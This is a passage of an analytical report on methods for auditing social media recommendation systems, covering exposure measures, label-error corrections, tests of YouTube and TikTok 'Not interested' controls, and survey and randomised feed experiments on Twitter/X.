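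The team first ran accounts with no history, 232 in Bishkek and 232 in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian. In Bishkek, the home page showed Russian and Kyrgyz videos equally often. In Kochkor, it showed slightly more Russian ones, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The researchers then gave other accounts a history of ten videos and had each follow recommendations at random for eight steps. Accounts that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults kept getting mostly Kyrgyz recommendations, but those that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos did not. Between the first step and the eighth, the odds that a recommendation was in Kyrgyz fell by two thirds. If half the recommendations had been in Kyrgyz at the start, a quarter would have been by the end.

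By the last step, English videos and videos without words were both more common than Kyrgyz ones. This more directly supports the fear that children will lose Kyrgyz than the fear that Russian will replace it. YouTube's search results provide stronger evidence about Russian. A search for a name spelled the same in both languages, such as Minecraft, had almost five times the odds of returning a Russian video as a Kyrgyz one.

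Escher and colleagues also tested whether parents could help by watching Kyrgyz videos for adults on a phone before handing it to a child. When an account watched such videos before the children's videos, Kyrgyz stayed ahead of Russian and English at all eight steps. Two channels alone offered more than 1,300 hours of Kyrgyz children's programmes, so supply was not the obstacle.

The same design failed in Algeria. The researchers expected YouTube to favour French, but it most often recommended recitations of the Quran, and they couldn't interpret that result without knowing what Algerians were worried about. The value of an exposure measure depends on its definition of harm, and an outsider may choose the wrong one.

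A legal definition can also be too narrow. The EU's DSA bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, but its definition of an advertisement covers only content the platform is paid to promote. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) also examined other commercial videos, such as influencers' paid endorsements. They ran three pairs of TikTok accounts for ten days, each pair consisting of a minor's and an adult's account with the same interests. Of the 7,095 videos they collected, 1,346 contained some form of advertising.

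KInIT's *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026) gives the measure they used:

profiling effect = personalisation rate − baseline rate

The personalisation rate is the share of an account's ads that match its interests. The baseline rate is the share of ads on the same topic among accounts of the same age with other interests. If 60% of the ads shown to a fitness fan are about fitness, compared with 15% for the others, the profiling effect is the difference, 45 percentage points, and the amplification is the ratio, 4. The difference has an advantage when a harm is rare, because a rise from 1 post in 10,000 to 4 is also an amplification of 4 but adds only 3 posts in 10,000.

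TikTok appeared to obey the law, since the formal ads it showed minors had no detectable profiling effect. But endorsements and brands' own promotional videos closely matched the minors' interests, with a profiling effect five to eight times as large as that of formal ads shown to adults. The effect was strongest for promotions that creators had not labelled as advertising. Three pairs of accounts are too few to show how common this is among teenagers, but they show that a platform can comply with the rule while its feed does much of what the rule was meant to prevent.

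### When the labels are wrong

Labelling has long limited these audits. Lahsaini, Lechiakh and Maurer (2024), in *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media*, collected 11,174 YouTube videos about abortion, but one person labelled only the 1% that they judged most prominent. They reported that 4% of these were misleading, a figure that leaves out the other 99%. The researchers acknowledged that studying how a feed narrows over time might require labelling everything.

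Language models make that possible for some languages, but no public model could transcribe spoken Kyrgyz. Escher and colleagues therefore paid students in Bishkek to label all 10,741 videos by hand. Two students judged each video, and a third settled disagreements. At 9 cents a judgement, the first two judgements per video cost about $1,900 in total. Two judgements for each of the more than 80,000 TikTok videos in the KInIT study would have cost at least $14,400 at the same rate.

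Automatic labels are cheaper but can distort the results badly when harm is rare. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags. Together they give the correction

true share = flagged share × precision / recall.

The precision has to come from the feed itself. Le and colleagues tested their classifier on 63 videos about mental health and 63 about other things. Using the description and the transcript together, it had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.87, and it wrongly flagged 26% of the other videos. Suppose it flags 30% of the videos in a feed. With the test precision, the corrected share would be 30% × 0.77 / 0.87, or about 27%. But half the test videos were about mental health, and far fewer videos in an ordinary feed will be, which leaves more room for false alarms. If p is the true share, then

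0.30 = 0.87p + 0.26(1 − p)

p = (0.30 − 0.26) / (0.87 − 0.26) ≈ 6.6%.

About four in five of the flagged videos are false alarms, which also make amplification harder to see. If the classifier flags 28% of the control feed, the two feeds look almost the same, but the corrected share for the control is 3.3%, half that of the other feed. The corrected figures are also rough, because an error rate of 26% measured on 63 videos could easily be off by ten percentage points. The true share could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 20%.

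A high score on a test set can therefore be misleading. In KInIT's audit of ads, two people checked 113 videos and agreed with the automatic label for the type of ad in 90.3% and 88.5% of cases. The errors were spread about evenly between the labels, which the researchers took to mean that the errors introduced no systematic bias. But about two thirds of the checked videos contained ads, compared with 19% of all the videos collected. If 10% of the "ad" labels and 10% of the "no ad" labels were wrong, the classifier would have missed about 575 ads and wrongly counted only about 135 videos as ads. The team did drop politics from the analysis after finding that its model struggled with AI-generated satire and with videos about Pakistani politics.

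Labelling errors can also change the feed. AutoLike liked every video its classifier flagged, including those flagged by mistake, so TikTok may have recommended more of the videos that the classifier mislabelled. This could account for part of the threefold increase in sad mental health videos. To find out, an auditor would have to hand-label random samples from both the steered feed and the control.

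## The case for testing what happens when a user says no

To audit exposure, someone has to decide which posts are harmful, and an outsider can get this wrong, as researchers found when they took their YouTube audit to Algeria. Testing refusals avoids this problem because the user has already said what she doesn't want. If she presses "Not interested" on a dieting video, an auditor can count how many dieting videos she still gets without having to decide which videos are harmful.

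Supporters of this approach regard a refusal as the clearest evidence a recommender receives that a user does not want something. People finish videos out of enjoyment, worry or inattention, but they have little reason to press "Not interested" on something they want. The company also supplies the button and tells users what it is for.

Recommenders respond quickly when a user shows interest. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a new TikTok account watched 25 cooking videos from a search and then every cooking video that TikTok recommended. Of the next 200 videos in its feed, 89 were about cooking, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything. Supporters of testing refusals argue that if a system that learns this quickly keeps serving cooking videos after a user refuses them, the company must be putting something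 else, such as viewing time, ahead of the user's request.

### Measuring a refusal

The feedback effect is the proportional fall in unwanted recommendations after negative feedback, compared with a control that gave none:

feedback effect = 1 − s(treated) / s(control)

Here s is the share of unwanted recommendations. If dieting videos make up 20% of the control's feed and 5% of the refusing account's feed, the effect is 1 − 5/20, or 75%. A value of 0 means refusing changed nothing, and a negative value means the refusing account got a larger share of unwanted recommendations than the control.

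The control group matters because feeds change by themselves. In one YouTube experiment, the assigned topic grew from 26% to 34% of recommendations, on average, for accounts that only reloaded the home page. Without those accounts for comparison, an auditor would have underestimated the effect of any button that kept the topic's share steady.

The result also depends on what the control account does. It can keep watching the unwanted videos, skip them, or press a button that sends no message. A refusal will appear to have a larger effect when compared with an account that keeps watching than with one that skips, so auditors have to report which control they used.

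### A placebo button for real users

The largest of these experiments used volunteers. For *Does this button work?* (2022), Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, offered people an extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, which describes the method, reports 22,722 participants between December 2021 and June 2022.

The extension randomly assigned each participant to one of six groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube a different message: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", or an instruction to remove the video from the watch history. In the control group, the button was a placebo that sent nothing. The last group had no extra button, so Mozilla could see how often people used YouTube's own controls. People who reject videos probably differ from people who don't, and the placebo controls for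 this because everyone in the main comparison had rejected something.

Mozilla paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person. It called a pair a "bad recommendation" if the two videos were too similar. Research assistants rated 44,434 of the 163 million pairs by hand, and a model trained on their ratings estimated the rest.

In the control group, 39% of the hand-rated pairs were bad. Tubefilter (2022) gives 35% after "Dislike" or "Not interested" and 28% after removal from the history, but it mistook these shares of pairs for shares of participants. Removing a video from the history therefore reduced the share of bad pairs by 1 − 28/39, or about 28%. Mozilla puts the reductions at 43% for "Don't recommend channel", 29% for removal from the history, 12% for "Dislike" and 11% for "Not interested".

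Most of the hand-rated pairs were ones that an early version of the model had flagged as risky. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates that only about 2.3% of all recommendations to the control group resembled the rejected video. If the 11% reduction also holds across all recommendations, pressing "Not interested" would reduce the number of similar videos per 1,000 recommendations from about 23 to about 20.

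That reduction could be an underestimate, though. Suppose 59 of the control group's 1,000 recommendations look risky and 23 of those are bad, which is 39%. After a refusal, suppose only 31 in 1,000 look risky and 11 of those are bad, which is 35%. The number of bad recommendations has fallen by more than half, but the rate among risky ones has hardly changed. Mozilla says its comparisons between groups remain valid, but a rate calculated only among risky pairs doesn't reflect a fall in the number of risky pairs.

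After participants used "Don't recommend channel", the clearest instruction, about 0.1% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video, compared with about 0.4% in the control group. That is a feedback effect of roughly 75%, but the button's name suggests 100%. Some participants may have returned to the channel through a search, although Mozilla thought this unlikely to explain every case.

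YouTube rejected the report. In a statement that 9to5Google quoted, the company said that its controls don't filter out entire topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers, and that Mozilla had not taken account of how its systems work. The first point is a fair objection to counting every similar video as a failure. Mozilla accepts that pressing a button once may not justify suppressing a whole topic, and that what a person does afterwards may justify recommending it again. But the risk of echo chambers doesn't justify recommending a channel that the user has asked not to see.

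### Refusing every time

A month before Mozilla's report came out, researchers at the University of Michigan used scripts to test much the same buttons. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) ran 140 sock puppet accounts, of which 139 finished. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right. It then repeated a single strategy 40 times. If the strategy was to press a button on recommended videos and the home page showed none on the topic, the account reloaded the page instead.

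The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the home page and beside a playing video. The table shows each action's effect on the final home page recommendations, averaged over the four topics and compared with accounts that only reloaded the page. It also includes Mozilla's figure where the action was similar.

| Repeated action | Topic's share afterwards | Feedback effect | Mozilla's volunteers |
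|---|---|---|---|
| Reload only (control) | 34% | | |
| "Not interested" | 3.5% | 90% | 11% |
| Delete videos from history | 7% | 79% | 29% |
| Dislike videos already watched | 14.5% | 57% | |
| Watch neutral news | 16% | 53% | |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 18% | 47% | 43% |
| Dislike recommended videos | 20% | 41% | 12% |

Liu and colleagues report a similar fall, 88%, for "Not interested", based on comparing each account's feed before and after the button was used. Alt-right videos disappeared completely, while videos from the political left still made up 10% of recommendations. Each of these figures rests on about 50 recommendations, so a single video accounts for 2%, and the overall pattern is more reliable than the differences between topics.

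"Not interested" also reduced recommendations from channels on the same topic that the accounts had not refused. "Don't recommend channel" almost eliminated the refused channels, but other channels on the same topic still supplied between 16% and 24% of the home page. Both buttons did roughly what their names suggest. YouTube says its controls don't filter out entire topics, but a user who pressed "Not interested" often enough could apparently get close to that.

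None of the strategies significantly changed the recommendations shown beside a playing video. The researchers used the same on-topic video for each measurement and concluded that the video on screen probably influences those recommendations more than anything the user did earlier.

Kaplan and colleagues made a more exact comparison on TikTok. They copied one account's viewing history to several new accounts, then made the copies behave differently. In a check of the method, four copies received about as many cooking videos as the original.

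For the first test, six copies of an account that liked cooking each went through 200 videos. Two kept watching the cooking videos, two skipped them and two marked them "Not interested". Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that used the button. The feedback effects are

skipping: 1 − 16/30.5 = 47.5%

"Not interested": 1 − 4.75/30.5 = 84.4%.

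If skipping is the control instead, the button's effect is about 70% (1 − 4.75/16). Accounts that pressed it had feeds statistically indistinguishable from those of accounts with no interest in cooking.

The researchers then ran a longer experiment five times for each of three topics. "Not interested" reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did in three of five runs for cooking, three of five for fitness and four of five for sports betting. The other five runs showed no significant difference. The accounts using "Not interested" watched each video on the topic before pressing the button, and watching a video normally leads to more like it. A user who presses the button at once might see a larger reduction.

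The significance test treats 400 videos from two accounts as separate observations. Recommendations to the same account depend on each other, so the test probably makes the differences look more certain than they are. The repetition across 15 runs is better evidence than any single result.

### When the user watches again

Relapse is the return of refused content after a user stops refusing it and watches it again. To test for it, Kaplan and colleagues continued each run for another 200 videos. One account kept refusing the topic, while its twin stopped refusing it and watched every video on it that appeared. The researchers counted a relapse if the twin received significantly more videos on the topic than the first account.

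| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Altogether, the topic came back in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and 5 of 15 after "Not interested". The button therefore seems to have a longer-lasting effect, although five runs are too few to rank the topics. Betting may also have come back less often because it is rare on TikTok, and an account can't rebuild an interest if it isn't shown the videos.

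These counts don't show how large a relapse was, and they leave out small ones. If the account that kept refusing saw 10 videos on the topic out of 200, its twin had to see about 25 for the difference to count as a relapse. The table would therefore show no relapse for a run in which the unwanted videos doubled from 10 to 20.

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* (2026), from the researchers' own university, reported that refused topics may reappear within minutes after a user stops pressing "Not Interested". The accounts where topics reappeared had also been watching those videos in full. No account stopped pressing the button and then scrolled past the videos, so the study can't show whether a topic would return for a user who had only grown tired of refusing it.

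Mozilla found that YouTube's feedback buttons had a small effect from the start. The effect did not change significantly between the first week and later months, so it did not appear to wear off. One volunteer removed from their watch history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens of similar medical stories and eventually the same video, though there is no control for one person's feed.

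A relapse can also mean that the recommender has correctly detected renewed interest. Someone who refused cooking videos during a diet may want them back when it ends. A recommender that ignored her new behaviour would be enforcing a preference she no longer had. But watching a video is poor evidence of a change of mind. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) points out that people may finish a video because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true. A man trying to stop gambling may refuse betting videos for a month and then watch one late at night. If the recommender then shows him more, it might be correctly predicting what he will watch next while giving him what he was trying to avoid.

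Newer controls don't settle whether a user's instructions or behavior should take priority. Trattner describes how Meta began letting Facebook users say in their own words what they want to see in October 2026. Meta says it combines those instructions with its existing signals, so an instruction can still conflict with what the user does next.

### Why volunteers and scripts got different answers

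"Not interested" prevented 11% of similar recommendations for Mozilla's volunteers and about 90% for the Michigan scripts. Both experiments tested the same platform, about two months apart, so neither the platform nor the date is likely to explain the difference.

Persistence probably accounts for much of the gap. Only 6,147 of Mozilla's participants rejected any video at all. Between them they rejected 30,314, or about five each, over as much as seven months and on any subject they liked. The scripts could refuse the same topic up to 40 times in a few hours. If every press removed 11% of whatever remained of a topic, 20 presses would remove

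1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 90%.

There is no evidence that YouTube's system works this way, but the arithmetic shows that a system can respond weakly to one press and strongly to many.

The number of presses isn't the only factor. In the TikTok cooking test, the two accounts using the button received only 19 cooking videos between them, so each pressed it about ten times. But they pressed it consistently, refusing every cooking video they recognised, and showed no other interests. A volunteer might reject one vaccine video, watch the next and then move on to football. Volunteers also brought years of viewing history to the experiment, while the Michigan scripts had a history of just 40 videos and could delete nearly all of them.

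The results also depend on where the researchers looked. The 90% figure is for YouTube's home page. Mozilla counted recommendations in the sidebar as well, and it too found that the buttons worked somewhat better on the home page.

The studies also use different definitions of what the user has refused. The Michigan team counted any channel on the assigned topic as unwanted, and Kaplan and colleagues counted any cooking video. Mozilla's raters judged how similar each recommendation was to one particular rejected video. In one of their examples, a participant rejected a Fox News clip in which the presenter Tucker Carlson attacked Justin Trudeau, and YouTube then recommended a clip of Carlson on transgender people. That is a bad recommendation if the participant was refusing Carlson, but not if they were tired of Canadian politics, and a single press of the button isn't enough to tell which.

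Mozilla's design could also have hidden part of the effect. Liu and colleagues note that volunteers could use YouTube's own buttons as well as Mozilla's. Participants in the control group who used YouTube's buttons were sending real refusals, which would make their feeds more like those of the other groups.

The results for "Don't recommend channel" are much closer, at 43% and 47%. The two studies measured different things, so the similarity may be a coincidence. It would also fit Mozilla's suggestion that the channel button is a specific instruction while "Not interested" is a weaker sign of taste. YouTube can act on a specific instruction the first time, but might need several vague ones to identify what they have in common.

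The volunteers' results show what occasional refusals achieve in ordinary use, while the scripts' results show what the system can do for someone who refuses everything on one topic. A company could accurately cite the scripts' results to show that its button works, even though most of its users experience what the volunteers did.

### What the response can and cannot prove

A weak response doesn't by itself show that a company prioritizes something else, because the system may have too little negative feedback to learn from. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), a paper on unwanted recommendations, reports on a sample of users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. They watched an average of 7,417 videos while the data was being gathered, yet only about 29% of these users gave negative feedback on even one. X's formula has a related weakness, since a penalty for predicted presses is small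 when few people press.

Companies influence how scarce these signals are. TikTok puts "Not interested" in the share menu or behind a long press, and YouTube's own controls took at least two clicks. Mozilla's one-click button raised feedback from 37 to 80 per 1,000 videos watched. That difference was not statistically significant because participants varied so much, but among those who gave feedback 50 times or fewer, there was a statistically significant rise from 23 to 50. A company that hides the control is therefore partly responsible for its lack of data.

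The recommender may also fail to recognise the topic. An auditor can check this by testing how it responds to signs of interest as well as refusals. If an account watches a few videos about the political left and YouTube starts recommending left-wing channels the account has never visited, the system has detected what those channels have in common. This happened in the Michigan study, where such channels made up 26% of the home page after the viewing phase. If refusals on the same topic then had little effect, poor recognition would be a weak explanation.

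The platform may also have disregarded refusals from test accounts. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) examined data released under European privacy law and found that TikTok's recommender may ignore explicit actions in some audit scenarios. If a sock puppet's refusals have no effect, the test may therefore show only that the platform didn't treat the account as a person. A strong response, such as the 84.4% fall in cooking videos, is harder to dismiss this way.

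Even if an auditor rules out all these explanations, the test shows how a company's system behaves, not why the company built it that way. The company's internal experiments could show why. *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment* (Bell, 2026) reports that US senators questioned TikTok in August 2026 about an experiment that had held back an algorithm safety feature. A New York lawsuit alleges that TikTok gave some children safety features that did nothing while it measured engagement and advertising revenue, according to *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (Tech Times UK, 2026). TikTok disputes the allegation. If it is true, the company compared working and placebo controls much as Mozilla did, but on children and with its revenue among the results.

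The law may not require proof of motive. Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the TikTok researchers, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't do what the platform promises is a "dark pattern", a design that misleads users, and breaches the DSA. TikTok had not responded to the outlet's request for comment when the article appeared. The button usually did reduce videos on the topic, so a case on these grounds would depend on what TikTok had promised, including whether users could expect a refusal to last.

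Even a strong response helps only people who press the button. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who use YouTube and adjusted the answers to match the age and gender of YouTube's users. About 44% didn't know that "Not interested" existed, although 94% knew about "Dislike". Among those who knew of "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it.

If awareness of the button is similar among everyone who gets unwanted recommendations, about 46% of them have used it. Even if it removed 90% of the unwanted videos for each of those users, the average reduction across the group would be about 42%, assuming everyone started with the same number. The 90% figure is generous, since many of them will have pressed the button only once or twice. People also can't refuse a video until YouTube has recommended it, so the button can't prevent the first upsetting recommendation.

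Some of the people most at risk may never refuse a recommendation. A teenager with an eating disorder may watch every dieting video to the end and want more, in which case even a button that works perfectly won't help her. A refusal also doesn't reliably identify harm. Someone might reject accurate news about a candidate he supports, and Liu and colleagues warn that users could use these controls to shut out opposing views.

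The button helps third parties even less. A neighbour who presses "Not interested" on the false accusation against the shopkeeper has already read it, and neighbours who believe it have no reason to press anything. Even if the feedback effect were 100% for everyone who presses the button, the shop could still lose its customers.

### What to record

A single percentage leaves out most of what a refusal test can show. An auditor should record six things.

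- Size: the feedback effect, together with what the control did and how often the topic appears in a feed with no history.
- Speed: the number of refusals before the topic falls to half its share in the control's feed. An effect of 90% after 40 presses is much less use than the same effect after two.
- Breadth: the effect on the same channel, on other channels covering the topic, and on each part of the app. The Michigan study would have reached opposite conclusions if it had measured only the home page or only the video page.
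- Persistence: the effect after the refusals stop. This needs at least two copies of the account, one that watches the topic again and one that scrolls past it, to separate forgotten refusals from a response to new behaviour.
- Effort: the number of taps between an unwanted post and the control, and the proportion of people who can find it without help.
- Use: the share of users who have ever pressed the button and how often they press it, with separate figures for groups at higher risk. Test accounts can't supply this, so it has to come from surveys, donated data or the company.

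## The case for asking people and measuring effects on them

An auditor learns nothing from a refusal test about a teenager who watches every dieting video to the end, because she never refuses one. To find out whether the videos are hurting her, someone has to ask her or compare her with similar teenagers who have different feeds.

Supporters of this approach argue that a post does harm only if it leaves someone worse off. An auditor can't establish that by labelling the post, since the same post can help one person and hurt another. A video about counting calories may be useful to a man with diabetes and dangerous to a girl recovering from anorexia. Nor can an auditor establish it from clicks, because people click on things that upset them as well as things they enjoy. On this view, an auditor who reports that 30% of a feed is "harmful" hasn't yet shown that the feed harmed anyone.

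An auditor who asks people what they want learns their stated preferences. Most recommenders rely instead on revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour. An auditor can also run an experiment on people's feeds.

### What Twitter's users said about their own feeds

In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues tested how well Twitter's ranking matched its users' stated preferences. They preregistered the audit, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, and reported the results in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

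The team recruited American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension hid the page while it recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each person. As a chronological baseline, the team also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds.

Participants then rated all the tweets from both feeds in random order. They judged how angry, anxious, happy or sad each tweet's author was and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they also reported whether it expressed hostility towards the other side and whether it changed how they felt about people on the left and right. For every tweet, they answered yes, no or indifferent when asked whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it when they used Twitter.

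The final data came from 806 people, some of whom took part up to four times. The table shows how three feeds differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations, which put answers to different questions on a common scale. Twitter built the first feed, and the researchers built the other two from the participants' answers.

| Outcome | Twitter's algorithm | Ranked by stated preference | Stated preference, with a hostility penalty |
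|---|---|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Reader's anger | 0.27 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Reader's happiness | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Hostility towards the other side | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Wanting such tweets | 0.06 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Wanting such political tweets | −0.18 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Twitter's algorithm raised the share of hostile tweets from 8.5% to 11.6%, according to the audit's appendix. That is about 1.4 times the share, or one extra hostile tweet in every 32. Readers also felt more of all four emotions the audit measured, including anger. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, since a company wants people to come back.

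People wanted the political tweets the algorithm chose only slightly less than those in the chronological feed, which showed recent tweets from accounts they followed. If yes counts as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1, the average answer was 0.47 for the algorithm's political tweets and 0.52 for the chronological ones. In both cases, people said yes far more often than no. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, but the extra time was not a sign that they wanted its political choices more.

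The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than American Twitter users overall, and all had volunteered to install the extension. They also had to consider every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many. Their own politics could have affected which tweets they judged hostile, but the results were similar when GPT-4 labelled the same tweets.

### Ranking by what people say they want

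Milli and colleagues built the second feed in the table from the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see. Those tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices. Their high ratings for how much people wanted to see them prove little, because the researchers used those ratings to choose the tweets.

Ranking by stated preference mostly removed tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side barely changed, making up 34% of political tweets in the algorithm's feed and 33% in the stated-preference feed. A platform that gave people what they asked for might show them more that they already agreed with, while still showing them attacks on the other side.

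The third feed shows that a small change can reduce this problem. The researchers subtracted half a point from any tweet that expressed hostility. A hostile tweet the reader wanted now scored 0.5, still above a tweet the reader was indifferent to, which scored at most 0, so the penalty only reordered tweets the reader had rated equally. But it halved the share of political tweets attacking the reader's opponents, to 17%, and the feed satisfied stated preferences just as well.

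Both feeds were simulated, and nobody read them as feeds. They also drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of which an engagement-based algorithm had selected. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find civil ones from the other side that people would be glad to read.

### What researchers have found since

X has changed its ranking system since 2023. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used newer data, from September and October 2024. This paper prompted Nikita Bier's reply about ragebait.

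The researchers asked 715 American users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. A language model scored the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed. The team then estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed, and correlated that ranking with each person's own. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, 0 that they were unrelated, and −1 that one reversed the other.

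Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X amplified were weakly mismatched with people's own, with a correlation of −0.15. Democrats accounted for most of this mismatch, with a correlation of −0.23 compared with −0.04 for Republicans. In a second study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

*Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI's account of the research, goes further than the paper in reporting that people react more often to posts they disagree with than to posts they agree with. In the paper, the posts people liked and reposted matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Only replies differed, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans.

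The evidence on replies is also thin. The team analysed 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be only about 65. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats argue with posts they dislike, which leads X to show them more such posts, but they say this explanation still needs an experimental test.

This study measured values, so it doesn't show how often X contradicts people's political opinions. The study and the 2023 audit both predate the system whose code X published in January 2026 and the boost X gave to friends' posts that July, so neither can confirm or refute Bier's claim that ragebait has fallen.

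### Experiments that change the feed

A person's rating of a tweet doesn't show whether the feed changed her, but researchers can test that by assigning people to different feeds at random. In the largest early attempt, around the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to replace some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones and measured attitudes for up to three months. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), people saw different political content and used the apps less, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarisation or political attitudes.

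This seems to suggest that ranking has little political influence, but Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation. In the summer of 2023, without X's help, they randomly assigned people to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. They paid people to keep the assigned setting, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Some participants already used the chronological feed, so the team could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

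Turning the algorithm on changed people's political views. Among the 1,206 people who had started with the chronological feed, 25.2% of those moved to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. On an index of all the policy and news questions, views moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on the 3,759 people who had started with it.

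The accounts people followed may explain the asymmetry. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8% of those who didn't switch. They would keep seeing those accounts if they later returned to a chronological feed. An experiment that turns off an algorithm after years of use could therefore find no effect, even if the algorithm had changed people earlier. The groups may also have differed in other ways, since people had to deliberately choose the chronological feed. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but the team couldn't rule out differences in personality.

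A shift towards conservative or liberal opinions isn't in itself a harm, so an auditor has to say beforehand which outcomes would make someone worse off. The experiment included a more direct measure, participants' life satisfaction, and neither switch had a significant effect on it.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the ranking of one kind of content on X and left the rest of the ranking in place in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, but the figures here come from the preprint.

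A browser extension intercepted each person's For You feed, and a language model scored the political posts on eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party and support for political violence. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts down the feed for some people and inserted more of them for others. Each of the two groups had its own control, and 1,256 people finished the experiment.

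Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan animosity. About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

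One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group and the other saw 23% more, yet their feelings changed by about the same amount. An auditor who only counted posts would have expected the first change to have about four times the effect. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the effects were equal, but they are a reason not to treat a change in exposure as a measure of harm.

*Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, points out that such experiments usually need cooperation that platforms rarely give. An extension avoids that problem but works only in a browser, so Piccardi and colleagues had to ask participants to stay off the phone app.

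### Questions that suit an audit

The questions in these studies were mainly about politics and passing emotions. An audit that also covers lost sleep, body-image problems or harassment needs broader questions, and three kinds are useful.

- Regret: "Do you wish you hadn't seen this post?" An auditor asks this about particular posts soon after the person has seen them. It can detect posts that people watch against their own better judgement.
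- Worth of time: "Was the time you just spent here worth it?" This comes at the end of a session and can detect a loss that no single post causes, such as a wasted evening.
- Recent bad experiences: "In the past seven days, did anything on this app make you feel worse about your body?" The auditor asks about several specific experiences, how often each occurred and how bad it was. This can find rare but serious harms that a small sample of posts would miss.

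Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many platforms already train models to predict people's answers to questions about individual posts and use those predictions in ranking. Auditors should write their own questions where they can, because if a company ranks posts by the predicted answer to a question, that answer is part of the proxy objective and no longer an independent check on it.

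Memory is one source of error. When Piccardi and colleagues asked people about their anger through questions in the feed, those who saw fewer hostile posts rated it about 5 points lower out of 100. The day after the experiment, the researchers asked how often people had felt various emotions while reading social media over the previous week, and found no significant difference. They concluded that the effect was probably short-lived. But the later question covered the same week in which people had been reporting less anger, so their memories, or the five-point scale, may have been too imprecise to show the difference.

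People forget bad experiences, or report older ones as if they had happened this week. These errors distort a survey just as a classifier's mistakes distort a count of posts. Suppose 5% of people had a bad experience and 70% of them report it, while 2% of everyone else reports one anyway. The survey gives 5.4%, which is nearly right only because the two errors almost cancel. If a new ranking cuts the true share to 3% among people randomly assigned to it, the survey gives 4.0% for that group, a fall of about 1.4 points when the real fall is 2. The survey understates the fall but gets its direction right, provided that people in both groups make errors at the same rates. This makes a difference between randomly assigned groups more trustworthy than a single rate.

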